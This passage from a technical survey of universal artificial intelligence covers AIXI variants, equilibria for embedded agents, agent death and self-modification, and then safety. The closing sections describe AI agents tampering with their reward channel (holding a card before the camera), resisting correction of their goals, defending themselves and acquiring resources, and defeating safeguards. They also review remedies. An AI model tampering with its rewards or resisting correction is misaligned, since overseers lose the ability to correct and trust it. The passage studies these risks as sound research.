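Suppose instead that going out ends all rewards. The Thompson sampler still goes out with probability 0.01 at each draw, so the probability that it has lost all future rewards within 300 draws is about 95%. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would have stayed at home.

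The optimality theorem also holds in this case. Once all rewards have ended, every policy earns the maximum still possible, so the ruined agent has no shortfall. For the same reason, a group whose members have all disabled themselves counts as in equilibrium.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that the problem goes beyond Thompson sampling. Asymptotically optimal agents must, in a precise sense, try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event either happens eventually or becomes inaccessible to the agent. Since one such event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to bring about its own destruction. The general theorem assumes that the agent can never be sure of near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that was sure of them could stop exploring. The result holds without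 this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

A group of agents can reach disaster sooner than a single agent. If ten agents explore independently and any one of them can end the rewards of all, 30 draws each carry the same 95% risk as 300 draws by a single agent. An agent that never explores can still lose its rewards when another agent explores.

### Equilibria for agents that treat their actions as evidence

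In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a different action assumes that the others' policies stay the same. An embedded agent may instead treat its action as evidence about what the others are doing at the same moment. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define new kinds of equilibrium.

In an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent $i$ has a mixture $\rho^i$ over universes that meets two conditions:

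1. The agent's policy is an embedded best response to $\rho^i$, the policy with the highest value when the agent conditions on its own actions.
2. The total variation distance between $\rho^i$ and the true distribution of the agent's history is at most $\varepsilon$.

The exact version, with $\varepsilon = 0$, runs into the zero-probability problem again, because an agent with fully correct beliefs gives probability zero to actions it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap with a sequence of mixtures $\rho_r$ that give every action a positive probability and converge to the agent's beliefs:

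$$\rho(e \mid h, a) = \lim_{r \to \infty} \rho_r(e \mid h, a)$$

The beliefs that sustain cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma, with a probability of mutual defection that shrinks towards zero, form such a sequence.

The definition builds on the dependency equilibrium, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 2007. In that equilibrium, a single joint distribution covers all players' actions, and each action with positive probability has the highest expected reward conditional on taking it. Meulemans and colleagues give each agent its own distribution.

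They also define an embedded equilibrium, in which all agents make the same assumptions about deviations. Nature or a designer determines which universes are possible, for instance only those where two players run the same program, and a distribution $q$ assigns each one a probability. To predict what follows an action, an agent uses the true probabilities if it sometimes takes that action and $q$ if it never does.

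| Equilibrium | What an agent assumes when it considers a different action in a single round | Allows cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The others' policies stay the same | No |
| Correlated | The others keep following private signals from a common source | No |
| Dependency | A shared joint distribution links the others' actions to its own | Yes |
| Subjective embedded | Its own beliefs, true or false, link the others' actions to its own | Yes |
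| Embedded | The shared distribution $q$ links the others' actions to its own | Yes |

Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, for a $q$ that holds the other players' policies fixed, and every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium. Neither converse holds.

### A game in which both players are wrong

Meulemans and colleagues use a one-round game with three actions to separate the subjective from the shared version. The entries give the rewards of player 1 and player 2:

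| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 2, 2 | 0, 7 | 0, 7 |
| **Player 1: B** | 7, 0 | 6, 1 | 1, 6 |
| **Player 1: C** | 7, 0 | 1, 6 | 6, 1 |

Suppose both players always play A and get 2. Player 1 believes that if it played B, player 2 would have played C, and that if it played C, player 2 would have played B. Player 2 believes that if it played B or C, player 1 would have matched it. Each therefore expects only 1 from leaving A, so neither ever tries. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium, even though either player would in fact get 7 by switching to B or C while the other kept playing A.

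A player with separate beliefs about the other player would correct the mistake. If it has learned that the other always plays A, and regards the other's choice as independent of its own, it expects 7 from B and switches.

It also cannot be an embedded equilibrium, because no shared distribution supports both sets of beliefs. Let $p(x, y)$ be the small probability that the shared distribution gives to player 1 choosing $x$ and player 2 choosing $y$. In the limit no deviation may be worth more than 2, so at some point in the sequence each must be worth at most 3. For player 1's choice of B, this requires $p(B,C)$ to be at least 1.5 times $p(B,B)$. The other three deviations give similar conditions, which form a circle:

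$$p(B,C) \ge 1.5\, p(B,B) \ge 1.5^2\, p(C,B) \ge 1.5^3\, p(C,C) \ge 1.5^4\, p(B,C)$$

Since $1.5^4$ is more than 5, all four probabilities must be zero. The full conditions then force the remaining deviations to have probability zero too, which contradicts the definition's requirement that every action have a positive probability.

When agents can hold any beliefs, few outcomes of a single-round game are ruled out as subjective embedded equilibria. An agent may believe that any deviation would coincide with the others choosing what is worst for it. A definite combination of actions is therefore an equilibrium if it gives each agent at least as much as that agent could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both meet this condition, but one player cooperating alone does not, because that player gets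 0.

### What the convergence theorems require

The main theorems concern an infinitely repeated game in which the agents see all actions, know their own rewards and play embedded best responses. Each agent's mixture must contain a grain of truth and must give every action a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues then prove:

- For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a finite time after which, with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the agents are in an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game.
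- If all agents also use the same mixture, their play comes within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium in which no agent expects to gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, given the shared distribution $q$.
- If the agents' priors treat the players' policies as independent, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, as it does for Kalai and Lehrer's players.

The general theorem follows almost immediately, because the agents play best responses by definition and the grain of truth makes their predictions converge. The theorem for a shared mixture is harder to prove. Its proof uses the shared mixture itself as $q$, so the theorem shows that the agents come to agree about what a deviation would imply, but not that they are right.

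### Learning to cooperate with a copy

One example in the paper follows two agents that are in fact identical but do not know it. They repeat the prisoner's dilemma above with $\gamma = 0$, so each agent cares only about the present round and threats of later punishment have no force. Each gives a prior weight $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other is an exact copy, and $1-\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from a class of deterministic policies. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy from this class defects in all of the first $k$ rounds when its opponent does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has the weight

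$$w_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\, m_k}$$

The weight rises because a copy always matches the agent, while an independent opponent would match it only by coincidence. If the agent conditions on cooperating instead of defecting, the probability that the other cooperates goes up by $w_k$. With these rewards, cooperation is worth $2w_k - 1$ more than defection, so the agent cooperates once $w_k$ exceeds one half.

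Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weight of the copy hypothesis, $w_k$, starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56. The agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth round on, and each further match strengthens the copy hypothesis. But if policies that never stop defecting against a defector have a total weight of 0.3, $m_k$ never falls below 0.3 and $w_k$ never exceeds 0.45, so the agents defect forever. Cooperation would then require $\alpha$ to exceed 0.23.

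Both outcomes satisfy the convergence theorems, so the theorems allow cooperation without guaranteeing it.

This cooperation is limited and fragile. Against an opponent that always defects, the agent with $\alpha = 0.2$ cooperates once, in the fourth round, and gets 0 instead of 1. The mismatch disproves the copy hypothesis, and the agent defects from then on, so it loses only 1 in total. Now suppose the two agents in the original example are alike except that one has $\alpha = 0.25$. That agent reaches a weight of 0.53 after two rounds and cooperates in the third, while the other still defects. Both conclude that they are not copies, and neither ever cooperates again. A prior that allowed for near-copies might avoid this, but agents do not necessarily benefit from being similar.

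A dualistic agent can learn to cooperate in the same way if it does not know the structure of the game. It only needs to give the weight $\alpha$ to an environment in which the other player's action always equals its own. It then falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other's, but its calculation and behaviour are the same as the embedded agent's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity can justify a high weight for a copy of the agent, but that a special copying environment is harder to justify. This argument is less convincing for universal agents, because a rule that copies the latest action is one of the shortest programs in AIXI's class.

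### Private histories

Agents in an unknown environment may see different things. If two delivery robots both found a bridge closed yesterday, both will avoid it today, and someone who starts watching today will see that their choices are correlated but not why. This cannot happen in a repeated game with visible actions, because all players have the same history.

Game theorists describe such links with a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Before play starts, a device sends each player a private signal, and each player's best response is to follow their signal if the others follow theirs. Traffic lights are an example. For learning agents, each agent's own history up to time $t$ serves as its signal for the rest of the game. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1995 that dualistic agents approach a subjective version of this equilibrium.

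Meulemans and colleagues extend the result to embedded agents under the same two conditions on their mixtures. After some finite time, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, each agent's beliefs given its own history are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and its policy is a best response to those beliefs. A similar theorem holds for agents with growing planning horizons and shrinking errors, such as RUI agents. The policies of these agents come within any chosen margin of a best response.

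In an unknown environment, the subjective Nash and subjective embedded equilibria become equivalent, since an environment can contain any link between an action and the percept that follows. They also exclude almost nothing, because false beliefs can make any deterministic policy a best response, and so make any set of such policies an equilibrium. In the proof by Meulemans and colleagues, the agent's mixture gives a weight of $1 - \varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$ to what really happens, $\varepsilon$ to a universe in which any departure from the agent's policy ends all rewards, and $\varepsilon^2$ to a universe of random actions and percepts. A departure rules out the true universe, and with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the universe where rewards end then outweighs the random one by a thousand to one. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the agent becomes certain both of what will actually happen and that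 departing from its policy would end all rewards.

Thompson sampling might lead embedded agents out of such traps, but applying it directly would destroy the cooperation between copies. That cooperation depends on the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. A Thompson-sampling agent draws one universe and acts as if it were real, so it ignores that uncertainty when it chooses an action. With $\gamma = 0$, it would defect whichever universe it drew.

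## Death, damage and changes to the agent's own program

Every agent described so far chooses its actions by a rule that nothing in its world can alter. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent is made of physical parts that can change. Orseau and Ring had already defined such an agent in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). Its world runs its program, limits its memory and time, and can rewrite or destroy it.

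### An agent that its world computes

Orseau and Ring build their definition in stages, starting with an agent that has a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computing steps per turn. On each turn it outputs an action and the program it will run on the next turn. Each program receives only the latest observation, so the agent has to write anything it will need later into its next program.

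In the next version, the agent only proposes a program, and the environment returns the one that the agent will run. The two might differ because engineers installed better code or an accident scrambled the proposed program. In the final version, the environment also does the computing. The agent no longer needs a separate time limit, because it gets only as much computation as the environment provides.

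Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's memory at step $t$, program and data together. Let $\rho$ be an estimate of how the world works, and let $u$ give each history of memory contents a utility between 0 and 1. The weights $\gamma_t$ make later utility count for less and add up to one. Orseau and Ring define the value of a history and the best initial program as

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\, \big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

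$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1\,:\,|\pi_1| \le \ell} V(\pi_1)$$

AIXI's choice rule maximizes over actions at every future step, whereas this definition maximizes only once, at the start, over initial programs of at most $\ell$ bits (about two million programs when $\ell = 20$). After the first step, the formula only averages over what the world may do to the agent's bits, and any deliberation by the agent is part of what the world does. Orseau and Ring conclude that only those who write the initial program, such as its programmers, make a genuine choice.

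They illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple local rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", remains intact, and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. If one design preserves the heart with probability 0.9 at each step and another with probability 0.99, their hearts survive for 9 and 99 steps on average. The second design is better whether it has learned to dodge the patterns or sits behind a barrier. It doesn't need to represent its utility function or be able to reason about itself.

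The definition therefore covers death, damage, self-modification and limited computation, all of which can happen to bits in a world. In their paper on Joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter agree that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

Their objection is persuasive, because the definition ranks programs without showing that a good one would learn, predict or plan. General guarantees are also hard to obtain. Orseau and Ring note that once the environment contains the agent's code, it can give any particular agent no reward while rewarding all others, so no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment. Useful results would have to depend on $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring say people lack insight into it. Under this definition, whoever compares the initial programs also needs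 the unlimited computation that the agent needed before.

The definition also does not mark where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. The boundary may blur as soon as the two interact, and Orseau and Ring leave open what it means for such an agent to live or die.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI's own mathematics suggests a narrower definition of death. Some programs in its mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies at this step:

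$$L_{\nu}(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

A policy needs the latest percept to choose the next action. If no percept arrives, the agent neither experiences nor does anything more.

Martin and colleagues prove that this kind of death affects an agent's choices in the same way as a state it can never leave, where every reward is zero. A policy's value is the sum of possible rewards multiplied by their probabilities, and missing probability and zero rewards both add nothing to that sum.

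Because death is worth 0, subtracting a constant from every reward can make an agent prefer to die. Suppose an agent can live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.4 at each, or die at once. Ignoring discounting, living is worth 4 and dying is worth 0, so the agent prefers to live. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, living is worth −6 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which policy is best, because every policy loses the same amount. Here an agent that dies early avoids the later subtractions. Adding an explicit death state would restore the usual result if its reward also fell from 0 to −1, since ten steps in that state would then total −10.

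Martin and colleagues prove that if no reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has a positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. They suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous.

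### Why survival looks like safety

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can never observe its own death. Suppose it considers two worlds equally likely, one safe and the other with a 10% risk of death at every step. The worlds otherwise produce the same percepts in the same proportions. Each step that the agent survives multiplies the weight of the risky world, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. The agent's estimate of the risk at the next step falls from 5% at the start to 2.6% after ten steps and 0.05% after fifty, even if the true risk is still 10%.

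Martin and colleagues prove that this shift happens whenever an agent survives a risk and its hypotheses include the safe counterpart of its world. They also prove that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk of immediate death goes to zero along the actions it actually takes. This limit concerns histories that continue forever, which have probability zero in a world with a constant 10% risk, but the agent's confidence still grows for as long as it lives.

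The update is reasonable in itself, because if both worlds really were equally likely, most agents that had survived fifty steps would be in the safe one. But every survivor in the risky world makes the same update and becomes overconfident, and no experience could correct that overconfidence.

The effect does not apply to risks the agent avoids. If jumping off a cliff is the only fatal action and AIXI never jumps, its experience fits a world where jumping is fatal and one where it is safe equally well. The relative weights of the two worlds therefore stay the same, and AIXI can keep believing that a jump would kill it.

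### Missing probability as ignorance

A program may stop producing output because it has entered an endless loop, which has no obvious connection to a robot being destroyed. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They propose that it may instead mean that some hypotheses make no prediction about what comes next.

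On this reading, a semimeasure $\nu$ stands for a whole set of probability distributions, all those that give every event at least the probability that $\nu$ gives it. Each distribution in the set divides the missing probability among the possible continuations in its own way. To obtain a single value from the set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the expected value. For a utility $u$ that is never negative, it is

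$$\oint u\, d\nu = \int_0^{\infty} \nu(u \ge b)\, db$$

For bounded utilities, this equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives. The agent therefore prepares for the worst case.

For instance, suppose an action leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and a reward of 0.2 with probability 0.3, and the remaining probability of 0.2 is missing. If the missing probability represents death, which counts as a reward of 0, the expected reward is 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.56. If it represents ignorance and these are the only possible rewards, the worst case assigns it to the smaller reward, and the expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst case would also give 0.56.

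Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives AIXI's standard value whenever rewards come from a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0. The two values agree because the worst possible continuation of a history that breaks off is then an endless series of zero rewards, which has the same value as death.

When zero is not a possible reward, reading an ending as death and reading it as ignorance can favour opposite actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction with probability one half before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$. If an ending is death, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. If an ending is ignorance, the worst possible continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every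 step, which raises the value of action 2 to 4/3. An agent that plans this way would choose action 2, which would be a bad choice if the interaction really does end.

In return, the ignorance reading removes the odd effect of subtracting a constant from the rewards. If the original rewards in the ten-step example range from 0 to 1, then before the subtraction the worst case after a break is worth 0 and living is worth 4. After the subtraction, they are worth −10 and −6, so the agent prefers to live both times.

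The 2025 paper also lets AIXI have any continuous utility function over histories, instead of rewards. Continuity means that events further in the future make less and less difference. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this condition guarantees an optimal policy, which may not exist otherwise. For example, if an agent receives $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, and nothing for never pressing it, pressing one step later is always better.

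Under the death reading, a designer can also assign a utility directly to histories that break off, so death need not be worth zero. Some of these assignments cannot be expressed as a Choquet integral. The ignorance reading has a technical advantage, because if a program can approximate the utility function and the probabilities from below, it can also approximate the resulting value from below. With negative rewards, this is not guaranteed under the death reading.

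Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and do not claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. They suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability, as Solomonoff's normalisation tries to do.

### The anvil objection

Critics of AIXI imagine a robot that runs it and drops an anvil on its own computer to find out what will happen. The anvil would destroy the machine that computes the agent's choices while the world went on, which makes it a different kind of event from a program that stops printing percepts. *The Problem with AIXI* suggests that such a robot, having learned about its camera, might even expect to see better without the lens in the way.

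Xia, who defends AIXI in that dialogue, first proposes training. Engineers could lower the rewards a little whenever the robot lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Rob has three replies:

- The robot would learn to fear what its trainers notice, which may not include every danger.
- Small, temporary punishments do not teach it to expect an endless series of zeros, and it might suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff.
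- It may work out that punishment comes from a person with a button, and test the cliff when nobody is there.

Xia then suggests adding programs that can halt or print a special symbol for death. AIXI's mixture of semimeasures already contains programs that stop, so Rob's answer also applies to the interpretation of stopping as death. He repeats his argument that programs that predict a sudden change are longer than programs that predict continuity, but he admits an exception for regular patterns. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff learner might well expect 2 and then zeros forever. But a robot's experiences as it approaches a cliff rarely follow such a regular pattern.

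Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. He argues that people once believed in souls separate from their bodies, yet mostly avoided destroying themselves. Wyeth at first disagreed. The two eventually found that they had different ideas of how AIXI should behave after actions it would not have chosen.

### Learning from overridden actions

AIXI's definition as an optimal policy doesn't specify what the agent does after a history containing actions it would not have chosen, because an optimal policy never produces such a history. The usual extension takes the record of past actions as given and plans as well as possible from there. Suppose engineers attach an electrode to the robot's computer that turns every choice of "left" into "right". The record then contains "right", followed by the usual results of going right. To the agent, this looks like an ordinary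 history with some poorly chosen actions, so it learns nothing about the electrode.

Wyeth proposed an alternative that ignores the recorded actions. Before each choice, the agent works out from its percepts alone what it would have done at every earlier step:

$$a^*_t = \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1 e_1 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

AIXI then plans from a history that combines these recomputed actions with its real percepts. In the example, this history contains a choice of "left" followed by a view of the robot going right. AIXI can therefore learn the electrode's effect as it would any other regularity in the environment.

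Wyeth's theorem makes the idea exact. Let $f$ be the rule that turns intended actions into actual ones, and let $\mu_f$ be the environment $\mu$ with this rule built in. The new agent, with its actions altered by $f$, receives every sequence of percepts in $\mu$ with the same probability as an unaltered AIXI in $\mu_f$. Their values are therefore equal:

$$V_{\mu}^{f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

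Here $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the new agent. If a program can compute both the environment and the rule $f$, then $\mu_f$ is one of AIXI's hypotheses. An anonymous AIXI specialist had similarly told critics that an environment where one action starts to have the effect of another at step 718 is still computable.

The argument for extending this from electrodes to anvils is less formal. Wyeth assumes that engineers have built a very good approximation of AIXI, and that they teach it about the world and tamper harmlessly with its computer before giving it powerful motors. The agent must also be able to see what its body actually does. It should then come to favour hypotheses in which the physics of its computer determines when its actions go wrong. Under the same physics, crushing the computer would make its actions go wrong permanently, perhaps with no further reward.

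This is a good answer to Rob's claim about simplicity. Before any tampering, a program that predicts disaster needs an extra rule, but after enough tampering, the program that predicts no disaster may be the one that needs it, because it has to exempt anvils from the physics that explains everything else. But the argument depends on how the agent generalises, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem shows only that the new agent does as well as AIXI would in $\mu_f$, and AIXI could still make a fatal mistake there before it has learned enough.

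The agent also never comes to believe that its choices depend on its computer. It treats the recomputed actions as free choices that something occasionally overrides. Wyeth expects this belief to persist whenever the machine works properly, because a purely physical hypothesis would have to predict AIXI's choices, and no computable hypothesis can do so exactly. The theorem covers damage to the agent's actions but not to its record of percepts, which must be intact for the agent to recompute those actions.

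Some readers of the proposal doubted that reasoning is what protects people. One argued that people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly, so an agent might also need something like pain. Wyeth agreed that such signals would be sensible, and added that without them engineers would have to keep the agent from damaging itself until it knew enough to protect its hardware. Another reader asked how anyone could explain to AIXI what its body is. No one would need to, because sensors could lower AIXI's reward when damage was imminent, long before it understood why.

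The most serious reply was that an approximation of AIXI can probably foresee the effects of losing computing power but cannot work out what a much more capable version of itself would do. Wyeth agreed that this was an open question. He had also considered that, after an upgrade, an approximation might regard its earlier, poorer choices as having been overridden and seek more computing power to prevent further interference, but he could not prove that it would.

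### Why an unlimited agent would not rewrite itself

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) presents a proof by Hibbard that an ideal agent never changes its policy, even when it outputs the policy it will use next along with each action. The proof assumes that the environment interacts with the agent only through observations and actions, that the agent can calculate all the relevant values, and that it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The agent's policy already makes the best choice after every history, so no other policy can be strictly better.

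Self-improvement is an awkward subject for AIXI and its reflective variants. People expect machines to rewrite themselves to think faster or better, but an agent with unlimited computation already thinks as well as possible.

AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, has room to improve. In *failures of an embodied aixi*, a discussion on LessWrong, participants considered connecting its output to its own source code. One objected that the result would no longer be AIXItl. Another replied that it would be AIXItl for at least the first step, but would probably replace itself with something useless because it starts without a good model of what changing its code would do.

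### Foreseeing a change of policy

An agent can also change itself by accident, or because a change brings an immediate reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models this by letting an action determine the agent's future policy. It distinguishes a "realistic" prediction, which accounts for the new policy, from an "ignorant" one, which assumes the old policy will continue.

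Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Pressing a button gives a single reward of 0.6 but installs a program that earns nothing afterwards. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5. Pressing it has a realistic value of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and an ignorant value of 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51, so only the ignorant agent presses it.

When AIXI chooses an action, it ignores how a change to its program would affect its later actions, unless it has learned to treat the new program as interference with them. Wyeth's version could learn this from similar but harmless changes. It could not learn to recognise an improvement in the same way, because it assumes that the actions it intends are already the best ones.

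Agents with self-models can handle such changes better. If Self-AIXI's self-model has learned that such buttons lead to bad behaviour, Self-AIXI values pressing the button at about 0.06 and refuses. In MUPI, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, the hypotheses can represent the change directly, because each one is a universe that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The hypothesis class includes a universe in which the agent acts normally until step 1,000 and then follows another computable program. If the agent lives in that universe, its mixture still learns to predict what happens, including the agent's own altered behaviour.

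The planning rule does not fully use this knowledge. An agent that plans $k$ steps ahead assumes it will control all $k$ actions and uses its self-model only for later ones. In the button example, an agent with $k = 1$ can refuse to press the button, but one with $k \ge 38$ presses it whatever its self-model predicts, because the steps after those it plans have less than 2% of the total weight. An agent that plans over an infinite horizon ignores its self-model. The growing horizon that repairs Self-AIXI's convergence therefore gradually removes its ability to foresee a change in its own policy.

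Realistic predictions may not be enough for agents that make small errors. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the 2016 model to such agents and, as a worst case, places no limit on what they can change. Small errors matter because discounting can make a large future loss count for very little now. For example, an agent that accepts any choice within 0.01 of the best might be able to install a program that works perfectly for 44 steps and then earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most $0.9^{44}$, just under 0.01, so the agent can accept the program. An agent that cannot change its program may make an equally small error now, but it chooses again at every step, so the error does not commit it to earning nothing later. The versions of embedded AIXI that use a RUI oracle tolerate such errors, although the permitted error may shrink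 over time.

No action by AIXI, Self-AIXI or MUPI can replace the goal that its planning rule uses, because maximising discounted reward is part of the agent's definition. A universe can still describe an agent that behaves as if it had a different goal. Meulemans and colleagues leave to future work how an embedded agent could safely change its decision procedure or goals while its later versions remain aligned with the earlier ones.

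## Safety in the 2024 textbook and in results on self-predicting agents

AIXI cannot replace its goal of maximising reward, but it may be able to take control of whatever produces the reward. Researchers call this reward tampering or wireheading, an older name that comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes. It differs from exploiting a badly specified reward because the agent interferes with the process that delivers rewards. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, introduces students to the wider safety research on AIXI, which includes this problem.

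### What the textbook covers

The last part of the book has two chapters, one on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one on the philosophy of AI. An adapted draft of the book's introduction, in Catt's doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains the division. The book uses AIXI as a model of how an AGI would act and looks for ways to solve or avoid the safety problems that the model reveals. It gives arguments on both sides of questions that have no clean mathematical answer, such as whether people should build an AGI or grant it rights.

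The introduction gives an informal argument for concern about AGI. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an AGI might try to defeat its own safeguards. People learned about the dangers of asbestos from the harm it did, but learning about AGI in the same way would be too dangerous. Simple goals are also dangerous. An agent told to maximise happiness might forcibly stimulate people's pleasure centres, and one told to remove all suffering might kill every creature that can suffer. Either agent would resist correction, because adopting a new goal would not serve its current one.

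For formal results, the introduction refers readers to earlier work, including Martin and colleagues' paper on death and Tom Everitt's 2018 thesis. Everitt defines misalignment and reward corruption mathematically and uses causal graphs to explain them. In the LessWrong discussion *new intro textbook on aixi*, a reader who recommends the book says it has only a little original mathematics, mostly to tie existing results together.

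Neither the table of contents nor the draft introduction presents embeddedness as a safety problem. The introduction mentions that AIXI is dualistic only in its suggestions for further reading, where it describes Orseau and Ring's measure of intelligence. According to the same reader, the book also includes some of Orseau's work on embeddedness. Problem 7 (parts of an agent with aims of their own) does not appear in the introduction, which assumes a single agent with a single goal.

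### Why an AIXI-type agent would seize its reward channel

AIXI receives its reward as part of each percept, so the machinery that generates the reward is part of its environment. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* distinguishes the reward the agent observes from the true reward, which reflects what its designers want. The two differ in some states of the world. For example, a cleaning robot might observe a reward of 0.6 per step for cleaning and 1 for covering its camera with a picture of a clean room, although the true reward for covering the camera is 0.

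In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward. In their main example, a box displays a number measuring how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number the camera reads. The agent can tell them apart by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

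An agent can have reason to run the test even if it expects the test to fail. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the camera hypothesis is true, the card earns 1 per step from now on. If it is false, the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to work, which is worth 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. The agent therefore runs the test if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 1.5%. This threshold is low because a failed test loses only one step's reward. If a failed test ended all future rewards, the probability would have to be above 60%.

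*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the agent could tamper with its rewards even if it had no chance to do so during training. It could work out later that its past rewards came from a particular mechanism, much as a bear trained with fish may realise that it can take the fish from the trainer. The optimal policy for long-term reward is then to control the mechanism.

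If an agent can tamper with its reward securely, it follows directly that the optimal policy is to tamper. A learning agent is less certain to discover that policy. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne rely on several assumptions, including that the agent has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis. AIXI can also hold beliefs that keep it from ever trying the card. None of this depends on embeddedness, because even a dualistic agent can act on a reward mechanism outside itself.

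It is unclear what the agent would do after it succeeded. A commenter in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter* says Hutter conjectures that it would keep protecting itself and acquiring resources. The commenter hopes it would instead alter its reward function until bliss required almost no resources, and in effect switch itself off.

Hutter's conjecture seems more plausible for an agent with AIXI's fixed choice rule. If such an agent receives a reward of 1 per step but has a 1% chance of destruction at each step, the value of its future is about 0.50 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Reducing the risk to 0.1% raises that value to 0.91, so the agent still has a strong reason to defend itself.

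### Remedies and their limits

In the keynote, Hutter lists several remedies and refers to the textbook's safety chapter for more. One is to remove the agent's incentive to change its goals by having it judge every plan with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the function so that every state earns 1, because the current function still gives those states their old scores. In another design, the agent judges plans by the feedback that people would have given if it had followed some harmless default policy, so it gains nothing by influencing the actual feedback. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites both as conditions that remove the incentive to tamper. But an agent that keeps its current reward function may also have a reason to stop people from correcting it. The first method also needs a reward function that the agent can apply to future states, whereas AIXI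 only receives a reward signal.

Everitt and Hutter, in *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, treat the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function $u$. This alone does not prevent wireheading. Suppose a robot considers two utility functions equally likely, one that gives a covered camera a value of 1 and one that gives it 0. An honest reward for covering the camera would be 1 with probability 0.5. But if the robot covers the camera with a card that guarantees a reward of 1, it will take that reward as proof of the first utility function and conclude that covering the camera was right.

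Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's actions. Let $P_U(r \mid s)$ be the probability of a reward $r$ in state $s$ according to the agent's beliefs about utility, and $P_W(r \mid s, a)$ the probability according to its model of the world after action $a$. The agent may take only actions for which the two agree. The card is forbidden because one model predicts a 1 with probability 0.5 and the other with certainty. For every permitted action,

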